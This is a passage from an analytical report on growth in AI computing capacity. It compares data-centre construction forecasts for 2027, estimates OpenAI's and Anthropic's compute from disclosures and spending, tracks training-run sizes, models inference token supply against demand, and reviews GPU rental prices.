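Two other sites could take the record during 2028. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* projects 4.5 million H100e in May, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects 5.1 million by the last quarter. If the second projection is right, the record will grow slightly less than twofold a year from the end of 2026, well below 3.3-fold. In power, though, these plans are close to the older baseline of doubling every year. Starting from the 300 MW that Colossus 1 needed in March 2025, that baseline gives about 2.7 GW by May 2028, roughly what Fairwater Wisconsin would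 need for its planned 2.26 GW of IT power plus cooling.

Total computing capacity could keep growing at the same pace even if the record for the largest site rose more slowly. In December 2025 the largest site had 470,000 H100e, about 3% of what was then running worldwide, so companies could have doubled the total without building anything bigger. Between 19 October and 5 November 2026, Epoch AI logged about 790,000 H100e of new capacity at seven sites, none of which overtook Colossus 2. The size of the largest site mainly reflects how much computing a company can and will put in one place. That matters for training a single model, although companies can also link several sites, and some already have on a smaller scale.

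### The dispute over 2027

SemiAnalysis expects 2027 to be by far the biggest year yet for data-centre construction. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) counts 60 GW under construction worldwide and forecasts additions of more than 50 GW in 2027. Shortly before its publication, Brad Gerstner of the investment firm Altimeter said on a podcast that SemiAnalysis's forecast, which he gave as 43 GW, was too aggressive. He thought builders would complete about 25 GW.

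Gerstner called his figure a "hunch". He reasonably suspects that shortages of power, labour and equipment will delay many projects, but he offered no count of sites to support the figure. SemiAnalysis based its figure on tracking individual buildings. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues show pictures of 40 campuses due to deliver more than 24 GW in 2027, most of them more than half finished, with cooling and electrical equipment already in place outside. They add that several hundred sites are at an advanced stage, that American hyperscalers have never started so much construction in a quarter, and that customers signed just under $1 trillion of binding leases in the first nine and a half months of 2026.

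SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells the database behind the forecast, and it repeatedly urges readers of the article to subscribe. Most of the site-by-site evidence is available only to paying customers, so outsiders cannot check the total. The firm also has some reason to be accurate, since its customers can compare its dates with what happens. It says it has often warned of delays that developers had not admitted.

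Public records show how demanding the forecast is. The 40 campuses would have to add an average of 600 MW each in one year. At the end of November 2026, only five of the 99 sites in Epoch AI's directory had reached 600 MW of IT power in total. If those 99 sites hold about 46% of the world's AI capacity, the world total was about 34 GW, and adding 50 GW within a year would multiply it by about two and a half.

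How much AI compute the two forecasts imply depends on which chips go into the new buildings. Abilene's B300 chips, from the Blackwell generation, provide about 1.24 million H100e per gigawatt. The second phase of Cedar Rapids, which Epoch AI expects to use Rubin chips, would provide about 2.5 million per gigawatt, less than Nvidia's own site design suggests. The table applies both figures to each forecast. Its results are somewhat too high because it treats all the new power as IT power for AI chips.

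| Power added in 2027 | All Blackwell | Half and half | All Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 GW | 31 million H100e | 47 million | 64 million |
| 50 GW | 62 million H100e | 94 million | 127 million |

If additions grew 2.5-fold in 2026, from 13 million H100e in 2025, they reached about 33 million. Assuming an even mix of chips, SemiAnalysis's forecast then implies that additions will grow 2.9-fold in 2027, slightly faster than the recent trend. Gerstner's forecast implies 1.4-fold growth, a sharp slowdown but still an expansion. Additions would fail to grow only if Gerstner's figure were right and Rubin chips also arrived too late to fill many of the new buildings.

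### Delays and cancellations

The satellite-analytics company SynMax judged that 40% of American AI data-centre projects due in 2026 were at risk of delay, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*, which drew on a report in the *Financial Times*. Projects involving Microsoft and OpenAI were among those likely to miss their dates by more than three months. The companies denied being behind schedule.

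Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) listed five sites likely to pass 1 GW of total facility power between January and July 2026. New Carlisle, due in January, passed it around March. Colossus 2, due in February, passed it in June, and Abilene, due in July, around the start of November. Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta still appeared to be short of 1 GW at the end of November, at about 0.8 GW each with the usual allowance for cooling, though part of their shortfall may reflect revised estimates. The same forecast correctly gave Colossus 2 a capacity of 1.4 million H100e in 2026. In this small group, three sites were two to four months late and two were at least six months late, but all five had most of the expected power.

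Delays of that length are too short to explain the gap between the two forecasts. If builders had scheduled 25 GW for 2026 and 50 GW for 2027, spread evenly over each year, a three-month delay at every site would move a quarter of each year's capacity into the next, leaving about 44 GW for 2027. A six-month delay would leave 37.5 GW, and a full year's delay would leave 25 GW. Gerstner's estimate therefore requires much longer delays than those seen so far, widespread cancellations, or a serious overcount by SemiAnalysis. If the count is roughly right, about 40 GW seems more plausible than either forecast.

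Projects that companies have only announced are much less reliable. Since 2021, the Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators, has tracked more than 350 proposals for campuses of over 100 MW. In *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), it expects half of them to be completed and half of those to reach their planned power, so that about a quarter of the planned power comes into use. That may be too low, since a campus that falls short of its plan still uses some power. The estimate covers proposals, many of which never reach construction, so the 25% does not apply to SemiAnalysis's 60 GW.

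Some sites stall after breaking ground. Construction of OpenAI's campus in New Mexico began in September 2025, but Cleanview, which tracks energy and data-centre projects, found that no buildings had gone up by April 2026. SemiAnalysis reported a delay there the same month. At Google's Goodnight site in Texas, the June 2026 timeline had 120,000 H100e in operation by the middle of that month, but Epoch AI's *Goodnight* still showed none in late July. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* compares OpenAI with its competitors, which suggests that some of these problems are specific to particular developers.

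A cancelled plan doesn't always mean lost capacity. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* recounts that OpenAI intended to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW and then dropped the plan. Microsoft took the adjacent 900 MW site, and OpenAI said it would put the capacity elsewhere. A list of cancellations by customer would show a loss of 900 MW, although construction at the site is going ahead. The continued construction is better evidence about overall demand than OpenAI's cancellation, because another company wanted the site as soon as it became available.

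### How far ahead the records reach

A large site typically takes two years to build, but build times vary widely. Among the sites Epoch AI had tracked by late 2025, reaching a full gigawatt took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction. At Fairwater Wisconsin, Microsoft replaced its original design for the land where nine additional buildings will go, and was regrading that land in May 2026. For these buildings, Epoch AI simply assumes an average build time of two years.

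The last stage is more predictable. In its work on construction times, Epoch AI allows 150 days after the roof is finished for fitting out the interior and installing racks before a building starts operating, and longer if the power or cooling isn't ready. A building meant to run chips by the end of 2027 should therefore have its roof by about the start of August. Satellite images taken next summer should largely settle the dispute between SemiAnalysis and Gerstner, at least about the buildings.

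Most sites that will open by the end of 2028 should already have broken ground, so the records cover that year too, though the opening dates could easily move by six months or more. The records contain very little about 2029 and later. Epoch AI includes a planned site only if construction has started and completion seems likely, which limits its dataset to the next two or three years. Any chart of its projected capacity will therefore flatten after 2028. A chart made in an earlier year would have flattened about as far ahead, so the flattening is not evidence of a one-time surge.

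Construction starts are a better early indicator because they would fall as soon as companies stopped breaking ground, while completions would continue for about two years. As of October 2026, SemiAnalysis found starts by American hyperscalers still rising steeply, driven mainly by two companies that it does not name. That points to high completions in 2028. The buildings may not be full, however, and Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues themselves suggest that processors and memory could replace data centres as the main shortage in 2027 and 2028.

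## Company disclosures and training runs: compute at the leading developers

Construction records usually identify a site's owner but often not its user. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two fastest-growing developers, own very little of the hardware they use. Analysts therefore estimate their compute from what is known about their power capacity and spending.

### OpenAI's gigawatts

OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has published its power capacity year by year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts OpenAI's figures to H100 equivalents (H100e).

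| End of year | Power | H100e | H100e per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 | 0.52 million |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 | 0.64 million |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1,743,000 | 0.92 million |

Between 2023 and 2025, OpenAI's electrical capacity grew 9.5-fold and its computing power about 17-fold. The remaining factor of 1.8 comes from better chips. Much of the 2023 fleet was A100s, and by the end of 2025 most of the computing power came from Blackwell chips.

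OpenAI does not publish its mix of chips, so Epoch AI assumes that the capacity OpenAI adds each year has the same mix as Nvidia's sales shortly before. For example, if Nvidia sold a million chips that need 1,500 watts each and a million that need 1,000, the first type would account for 60% of the power. Epoch AI would then assume that 60 MW of every 100 MW OpenAI added went to chips of that type.

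The first figure in the series is the least reliable. OpenAI seems to round to the nearest 0.1 GW, so "0.2" could mean 0.15 to 0.25, and power could have grown by a factor of 7 to 13. Epoch AI also allows a 10% chance that the figures include cooling, which would lower its compute estimate. Its 90% interval for compute at the end of 2025 is 1.25 to 2.19 million H100e.

OpenAI's reported cloud bills, $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, provide a check. The conversion is

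H100e = yearly rate of spending ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours).

This method gives 1.64 million H100e at the end of 2025, close to the estimate from power. For the end of 2024 it gives 506,000, a third more than the power method. OpenAI's compute therefore grew 3.2-fold in 2025 by this method and 4.5-fold by the power method. The two-year gain is more reliable than the growth in either year.

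### Anthropic's spending

Anthropic has not published a comparable series for power, but its spending is now well documented. In October 2026 it filed a prospectus for a share listing, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and added third-quarter results a week later. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The table's figures for the years between come from press reports and the prospectus.

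| Period | Compute spending | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.43 billion | $0.43 billion |
| 2024 | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 2025 | about $7 billion | about $7 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | $3.3 billion | $13 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $5.6 billion | $22 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | nearly $10 billion | nearly $40 billion |

*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives the second-quarter figure of $5.6 billion. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) gives a half-year total of $8.9 billion, which leaves $3.3 billion for the first quarter. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's spending grew about fourfold a year over the whole period, compared with threefold for OpenAI.

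The latest jump in spending overstates the growth in compute. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of its third-quarter compute under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than its multi-year contracts, according to the amended filing reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic has not disclosed the premium. If it was 50%, the same compute would have cost $3.3 billion under multi-year contracts, and the whole quarter's compute would have cost a little over $8 billion.

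Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had 1.19 million H100e of computing power at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 0.84 to 1.72 million. It started from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 GW. OpenAI wanted to show that it was ahead, so it had a reason to guess low. Epoch AI also assumed that Amazon's Trainium2 chips accounted for about half of that power.

The prospectus allows a rough check of Epoch AI's estimate. At the $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e-hour that Epoch AI derives from a 2025 survey of long rentals, $13 billion a year would rent 0.9 to 1.2 million H100e. That is slightly below the central estimate but well within its range, and Anthropic probably pays less for Trainium chips than the survey prices. Anthropic also disclosed in April 2026 that it was using more than a million Trainium2 chips, which alone come to about 660,000 H100e.

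Anthropic had an estimated 209,000 H100e at the end of 2024, so its compute appears to have grown 5.7-fold in 2025. But the 2024 estimate is based on spending and the 2025 estimate on power, and Anthropic's reported spending rose only 2.7-fold from 2024 to 2025. The difference could be because Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year. Growth of 5.7-fold is possible, but much less certain than OpenAI's 17-fold growth over two years.

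### Capacity in 2026

OpenAI has also applied for a share listing, but confidentially, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. The best figures for its 2026 compute are therefore forecasts. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times what it spent the year before. Epoch AI noted in May that some outside analysts expect OpenAI and Anthropic each to have 5–6 GW by the end of the year.

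The two forecasts for OpenAI are consistent. If its capacity grew steadily through 2025, it averaged about 1.1 GW, at a cost of roughly $14 billion per gigawatt for the year. At the same cost, $50 billion pays for an average of 3.5 GW in 2026, which implies about 5.7 GW at year-end. Both 2026 figures would be lower if OpenAI had to pay that year's higher rental prices for much of its capacity.

Anthropic's capacity is harder to estimate. At OpenAI's cost per gigawatt, Anthropic's third-quarter spending would pay for 2.8 GW. At about $9 billion per gigawatt, the rate implied by Anthropic's first-quarter bill and the 1.4 GW in OpenAI's memo, it would pay for more than 4 GW. Both estimates are probably too high because of the premium on short-term compute. Reaching 5 GW by the end of December would therefore require very rapid growth late in the year.

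Anthropic has arranged for much more compute. In April it secured up to 5 GW of new capacity from Amazon, and Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic's agreement with Google and Broadcom should provide about 3.5 GW, starting in 2027. By early November its purchase commitments and leases, almost all for compute and infrastructure, came to $895.4 billion, according to Rijo. That total cannot be converted into H100e, because it covers power and buildings as well as chips, and some of the contracts run for 20 years. Spread evenly over ten years, it would still be about $90 billion a year, more than twice the third-quarter rate. Anthropic buys compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, so much of what it signed for in 2026 should arrive in 2027 and early 2028.

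### Single training runs

Records of the compute used to train individual models go back further than records of any company's total compute. In December 2026, Our World in Data, which publishes charts on long-run global trends, used Epoch AI's database to show that training compute for notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. Notable models include those that set a new state of the art or came into wide use. The highest estimate is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Grok 4 used a little over half as much, at 5 × 10²⁶.

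OpenAI's and Nvidia's disclosures about the hardware make the estimate for GPT-6 Astra plausible. Brockman called the model's training run OpenAI's first on more than 100,000 GPUs, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang identified the GPUs as Blackwell chips, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. If they were GB200s, 100,000 of them would equal 253,000 H100e, with a rated 8-bit speed of 5 × 10²⁰ operations a second. At that speed the run would take 22 days. Training usually achieves about a third of the rated speed, so about two months is more realistic, or four if OpenAI used 16-bit numbers.

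The largest runs have probably fallen behind the long-run trend. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. At a third of their rated 16-bit speed, that is about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. GPT-6 Astra came out three and a half years later and used 45 times as much, so

45^(1/3.5) ≈ 3.0-fold a year.

If the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 4.3-fold a year since GPT-4, it would have reached 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026, almost four times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Even if that estimate were doubled, the growth rate would be only 3.6-fold a year. The record for a single run has risen even more slowly since Grok 4 came out in July 2025, by a factor of 1.9 in 14 months.

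GPT-4 was itself a big jump over earlier models, which makes growth since then look slower. The data are also seriously incomplete, since about half of the 1,102 notable models have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading models. The seven highest estimates are all for models from OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google, which leaves out Anthropic, whose spending has been growing fastest. An undisclosed run could already have used more compute than GPT-6 Astra.

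OpenAI also chose to make its runs smaller for a time. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, mainly because OpenAI was getting better returns from the later stages of training and didn't want to delay the release by scaling those up. OpenAI's total compute still more than quadrupled that year, on the power-based estimate. Epoch AI correctly predicted at the time that OpenAI would return to larger runs with GPT-6. OpenAI plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online next. If it used all of them for as long as the GPT-6 Astra run, with the same chips, the run would take 3.8 × 10²⁷ operations. Growth of 4.3-fold a year from GPT-4 would have reached roughly that level in the autumn of 2026, so the run would be behind that trend by however long after then OpenAI completes it.

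### Training, experiments and inference

A developer can do a record training run with a small part of its chips. The GPT-6 Astra cluster had about 15% of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025, and a smaller share by the model's release. Running at its rated speed for a full year, the end-2025 fleet could perform 1.1 × 10²⁹ operations. If the fleet ran at a third of that speed, the GPT-6 Astra run would use 2.6% of the year's total, or about 5% with 16-bit numbers.

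Most of the rest goes to experiments and inference. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about equally in 2025 between inference and R&D, which includes training. In 2024, R&D had a larger share, and most of it went to experiments rather than the final training runs of released models. Anthropic still spent more than half of its compute budget on research and training in 2025.

OpenAI's compute spending shifted quickly towards inference. In 2024 the company spent $6.8 billion on compute, with about $5 billion going to research and development and less than $2 billion to inference. In 2025 it spent around $8 billion on each, so inference accounted for about two thirds of the increase. Applying these shares to OpenAI's year-end capacity suggests that its compute for research and training roughly tripled in 2025, while its compute for inference grew eight- or ninefold.

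Final training runs use too little of developers' total compute for their completion to leave many chips idle. This weakens one version of the case for a one-time surge, in which developers need a huge stock of chips to train a generation of models and then stop buying. The larger risk to the build-out is that users' demand for inference stops growing.

The split also matters for forecasts of AI capabilities that rely on research compute, such as Whitfill and colleagues'. OpenAI's total compute grew 17-fold in two years, but if a growing share of it serves users, research compute grew by less, and the 17-fold figure is too high for those forecasts.

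### The share argument

In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, Josh You of Epoch AI argues that compute at the leading developers cannot keep growing as fast as it has. The argument has four steps:

1. OpenAI and Anthropic have been increasing their compute faster than the world has.
2. Part of their growth is therefore a rising share of the world's compute.
3. A share cannot exceed 100%, so that part of their growth must end.
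4. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's, unless the world's speeds up.

The arithmetic is

growth of a developer's compute = growth of the world's compute × growth of its share.

If the leading developers quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, their share grows by a third each year. In Josh You's example, their combined share starts at 20%, doubles in about two and a half years, and passes 80% within five.

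The estimate that the world's stock of AI compute grows threefold a year now looks too high. If the amount added each year keeps growing 2.5-fold, the stock's yearly growth would fall from 2.67-fold in 2026 towards 2.5-fold, as calculated in the section on chip sales. The leading developers' share of the stock would then rise much faster than it would with threefold growth.

| End of year | Share if the world's stock triples every year | Share if additions grow 2.5-fold a year |
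|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20% | 20% |
| 2026 | 27% | 30% |
| 2027 | 36% | 47% |
| 2028 | 47% | 74% |
| 2029 | 63% | over 100% |
| 2030 | 84% | |
| 2031 | over 100% | |

If the world's compute grows along the slower path, fourfold growth at OpenAI and Anthropic becomes impossible during 2029, two years earlier than in the original example. Their growth would have to slow before then, because other users will not give up all their chips.

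### Whether the leaders' share is really 20% and rising

Epoch AI published estimates for five developers in September 2026, after the essay appeared.

| Developer | H100e at the end of 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
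| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI and Anthropic together had 2.9 million H100e. That is 18% of the 16 million in operation worldwide if chips take one quarter to install, or 24% of 12 million if they take two quarters. All five developers had 6.1 million, which is 38% or 51% of those respective totals. The starting share of 20% is therefore reasonable, though it depends more on the installation lag than on anything known about the two companies.

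The figures for Google and Meta are much less certain, because both companies also use their chips for other things. Epoch AI starts from about 3.4 million H100e in operation at Google. Google's finance chief has said that around half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models use 35% of the cloud half and that DeepMind uses 57% of the other half, which gives 46% overall, or 1.58 million H100e. It assumes that about half of Meta's compute goes to the company's AI laboratory, based partly on analysts' remarks on a podcast.

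The evidence that OpenAI's share has been rising is stronger. Its compute grew 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, while the world's stock grew about eight- or ninefold, so its share roughly doubled. The forecasts for 2026 also suggest a rising share. If OpenAI and Anthropic each have around 5.5 GW at the end of the year, and new capacity is about as efficient as Blackwell chips, they would together have some 12 million H100e. If additions grow 2.5-fold and chips take one quarter to install, about 42 million H100e will be in operation worldwide, and the two companies' share will be a little under 30%. That is close to the figure in the right-hand column of the table, but it would be lower if Anthropic falls short of 5 GW.

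### Who has the rest, and whether they will part with it

More than half of the world's AI compute is probably outside these five laboratories. Some of it runs recommendation systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see on Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. Some also goes to smaller language-model developers, companies that run freely downloadable models, and work on images, biology and robotics.

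OpenAI and Anthropic cannot buy all this capacity, because long contracts tie up much of what cloud companies rent out, and Meta has little reason to rent out chips that earn more in its own products. Its recommendation systems support an advertising business that brings in more than $200 billion a year. The leaders' share could therefore stop rising at 50% or 60%. With additions growing 2.5-fold a year, fourfold growth would take the two companies past 50% early in 2028 and past 60% by the middle of that year.

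A large deal in 2026 showed that compute can change hands quickly. Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, for up to $15 billion a year. By October the two companies' agreements were worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, according to Forlini. Colossus 1 alone added a quarter to the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025, but it didn't add any chips to the world total, so counting both Anthropic's growth and SpaceXAI's construction as new capacity would count those chips twice.

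### Whether the leaders can pull up the total

The table uses a fixed growth rate for the world's compute, but OpenAI and Anthropic are part of that total, and their orders are a reason to make more chips. If they start with 20% of the world's stock and quadruple their compute every year while everyone else's grows 2.75-fold, the world's stock triples in the first year. At those rates, the two companies' share reaches only 62% after five years and never reaches 100%. But the world's growth has to speed up every year, from threefold in the first year to 3.5-fold in the sixth, and it approaches fourfold after that.

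The share argument implies that either the leading developers' compute will grow more slowly or total production will accelerate. Josh You accepts this, but it is unclear whether chip makers and cloud companies can keep up.

Additions show no sign of accelerating so far. They have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, while OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold. Even SemiAnalysis's construction forecast for 2027 implies growth of only about 2.9-fold. The leading developers have so far grown largely by taking a larger share of the total, which was growing more slowly.

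### What fourfold growth would cost

Once the leaders' share stops rising, fourfold growth at the top requires fourfold growth in the world's additions. The necessary increase in spending is

growth of capex = growth of additions ÷ growth in compute per dollar.

Chips have historically delivered about 30% more compute per dollar each year, so capex would have to grow 3.1-fold a year for compute to grow fourfold. In 2025, newly installed compute grew 2.7-fold while the hyperscalers' capex rose 70%, a 1.6-fold increase in compute per dollar. Even at that rate, capex would have to grow 2.5-fold every year. The 2025 rate is probably too favourable for a long forecast, because it may partly reflect a shift of spending from other equipment to AI chips, which can't continue indefinitely.

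Josh You projects AI capex forward from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. If it grew 2.5-fold a year, it would reach $6 trillion in 2029 and almost $16 trillion in 2030. If it grew 3.1-fold a year, it would reach over $9 trillion in 2029 and $29 trillion in 2030. Since $1 trillion is almost 1% of world output today, the 2030 figures equal roughly 14% and 25% of today's output. Josh You concludes that spending could grow this fast only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically.

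That conclusion is convincing for fourfold growth, but it has little bearing on slower expansion. If the leaders' share levelled off while additions kept growing 2.5-fold a year, their compute growth would slow from fourfold to 2.5-fold a year, and each tenfold gain would take 30 months instead of 20. Growth at OpenAI or Anthropic could slow in this way while compute worldwide continued to expand.

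Josh You does not expect progress to stop abruptly if growth slows further. If capital spending stayed level, the stock of compute would still grow for some years, and developers could keep training new models with the compute they already had.

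## Records of use and rental prices: is the new capacity needed

Inference accounts for most of the recent growth in OpenAI's compute, so the build-out now depends heavily on how much people use the finished models. The evidence on use comes from counts of the text models process, the prices and limits customers face, and developers' revenue.

### What a token count measures

Companies measure the use of language models by the number of tokens the models read and write. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) cites two totals from spring 2026. Google said it was processing 1.2 billion tokens a second across its products, and the research group Exponential View estimated the total for all providers at 40 quadrillion a quarter, or about 5 billion a second. Both had been growing about tenfold a year.

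Token counts give every token equal weight, although tokens differ greatly in cost. In May 2026 a million output tokens cost $30 from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and $4 from Kimi K2.6, a freely downloadable Chinese model. Processing input tokens also costs much less than generating output tokens, and input tokens are far more numerous. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, the average request has about 6,000 input tokens and 800 output tokens. If Google's traffic has eight input tokens for every output token, its 1.2 billion tokens a second include only about 130 million output tokens. Many of those are in the free summaries above search results.

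Tenfold growth in tokens can mean much less than tenfold growth in computation if small models handle most of the new traffic, or more than tenfold if requests are getting longer. Price changes also make the growth harder to interpret, because some of it comes from customers who would not have paid last year's price.

### How many tokens the newest chips could produce

In a supply-side calculation, Epoch AI assumed that Kimi K2.6 runs on every GB200 and GB300 chip sold by the end of 2025. Those 3.4 million chips, in 48,000 racks, provide about 40% of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI also required that every user receive at least 35 tokens a second, roughly the slowest speed that feels acceptable.

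A model handles a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it reads the whole input at once and stores intermediate results. In the second, called decoding, it writes the answer, reading its weights from memory again for every token. Epoch AI estimates each stage's duration as the longer of the time needed for arithmetic and the time needed to move data.

Suppose a GB200 rack serves *B* users at once, each with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. Prefill needs about 1 millisecond of arithmetic per user and very little data movement. Decoding needs about half a millisecond of arithmetic per user but much more memory traffic. Kimi's trillion parameters take up 500 gigabytes, and the rack can fetch 576 terabytes a second, so one pass takes 0.87 milliseconds and a thousand passes take 868 milliseconds. Fetching the stored results adds half a millisecond per user.

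Operators can overlap the two stages by using the arithmetic units for one batch's prefill while the memory is busy with another batch's decoding. The time for a full cycle is then

cycle time = the larger of 1.5*B* and 869 + 0.5*B* milliseconds.

The memory and arithmetic limits are equal at about 869 users. With fewer users, memory is the limit, and adding users raises output because they share the same pass through the model. Beyond that point, arithmetic is the limit, and adding users only slows everyone's answers. The ceiling is 1,000 tokens per 1.5 milliseconds, or about 670,000 a second. Many operators use a small model to predict several tokens ahead, which the large model checks in a single pass. This triples decoding speed while memory is the limit, so a rack gets close to its ceiling with fewer users. Epoch AI's fuller calculation gives a little over 600,000 tokens a second.

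Real systems fall short of such figures. Epoch AI adjusted the model to fit 111 measured runs from SemiAnalysis's public collection. The runs used Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same basic design. In the best fit, chips reached 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. This cut the estimate to 400,000 tokens a second per GB200 rack. The adjustment is an extrapolation, because even the largest measured runs used far fewer chips than a full rack.

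Across all the racks, capacity came to about 20 billion output tokens a second for requests with 8,000 input tokens, 6 billion with 25,000 (typical of coding agents) and 0.5 billion with 128,000 (a long agent session). Most of this 40-fold range comes from counting only output. Including input, the chips would process about 180 billion, 156 billion and 65 billion tokens a second, less than a threefold range. Epoch AI treats every request as a single turn, but agents can often reuse stored results from earlier turns, so the figure for long sessions is probably too low.

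### When demand would overtake supply

Epoch AI expects this capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year. Arithmetic speed was growing 3.4-fold a year and memory speed 4.1-fold, and the slower of the two limits long-run growth. Epoch's later estimates are 2.67-fold growth in the total stock of compute in 2026, from the calculation in the section on chip sales, and 4.6-fold growth in capacity for agentic inference in one year.

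If demand grows tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold, demand gains on supply by a factor of 2.9 every year, and

years until they cross = log(supply ÷ demand) ÷ log(10 ÷ 3.4).

The table starts from Exponential View's figure of 5 billion tokens a second and treats it as if it were from the end of 2025, the date of the capacity figure. The answer depends on whether all of those tokens are output.

| Input and output tokens per request | Output capacity per second | Crossing if the 5 billion are all output | Crossing if they include input |
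|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 15 months | 3.3 years |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 2 months | 3.2 years |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 0.5 billion | already passed | 2.4 years |

Epoch AI compares the 5 billion figure directly with output capacity, as in the third column. But Exponential View counts tokens processed, and Epoch AI assumes that Google's similar figure includes input. The last column therefore looks like the fairer comparison, and in that column the crossing comes in 2028 or 2029.

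Neither column is reliable. If demand for a model of fixed size grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, the 15 months would become 3.6 years. Such slower growth is quite possible, since nobody knows how much of the growth in tokens comes from small models. If all the traffic ran on models that cost four times as much to serve as Kimi, the 3.3 years would fall to two. The calculation also understates supply by leaving out 60% of the world's compute, and overstates it by assuming that none of the newest chips are used for research.

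Epoch AI's other estimate of demand is based on software engineers' use of AI. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or about a million output tokens per person per day. Some Apple engineers may reportedly spend up to $300 a day, which would buy 25 million output tokens from Kimi. If the roughly 14 million engineers who use AI daily used it at these rates, they would need between 0.2 and 4 billion output tokens a second. The upper figure isn't a realistic forecast, because at $300 a day each, those engineers would spend about $1.5 trillion a year, more than the world spends on AI chips and data centres.

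Epoch AI concluded in May that a "compute crunch" was probably near, particularly for long agent sessions, though it stressed the uncertainty. The token totals alone only weakly support that conclusion. But a shortage can arise well before the totals cross, because developers reserve much of their compute for research, the best models are larger than Kimi, and usage peaks during the day. Prices and limits are more direct evidence of whether a shortage has begun.

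### Chip rental prices

Many firms rent out AI chips by the hour, and several indices track what they charge. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes an index that combines advertised prices with surveys of contracts, weighted so that the average does not jump when the mix of sellers changes. Other indices use only completed deals. The reported prices can differ considerably. In October 2026, one index of H100 transactions stood at $2.74 an hour while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

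| Date | Chip and measure | Price per hour |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | H100, Silicon Data | $3.06 |
| June 2025 | H100, Silicon Data | $2.36 |
| 25 May 2026 | H100, Ornn | $2.94 |
| Mid-October 2026 | H100, transactions | $2.74 |
| 24 November 2026 | H200, Ornn | $6.53 |
| 28 November 2026 | B200, implied price | $9.52 |
| 28 November 2026 | B300, implied price | $10.85 |

Chips normally lose rental value as they age. If new chips deliver 30% more compute per dollar every year, an old one should rent for about 23% less each year, or 2% less each month. *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (Crosley, 2025) reports that the Silicon Data index fell 23% in nine months, somewhat more than the 18% that ageing alone would explain. Chips were becoming easier to get during that period.

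Rents rose in 2026, reversing the earlier trend. In April, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that H100 rents had risen 40% and described a rush for chips at cloud companies. Ornn's measure reached a record on 25 May and then fell by 3–9%, according to Leodex's *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike, Bloomberg Terminal index shows*. *直击英伟达财报电话会，Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (王 and 谭, 2026) reports that Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors on 17 November that customers were renewing long leases on Hopper chips at up to twice the original price. She also said that B300 rents had risen more than 60% since launch. Kress was speaking for the company that sells the chips, and "up to twice" describes the most favourable cases. Even so, older chips should not be gaining value unless newer ones are hard to get.

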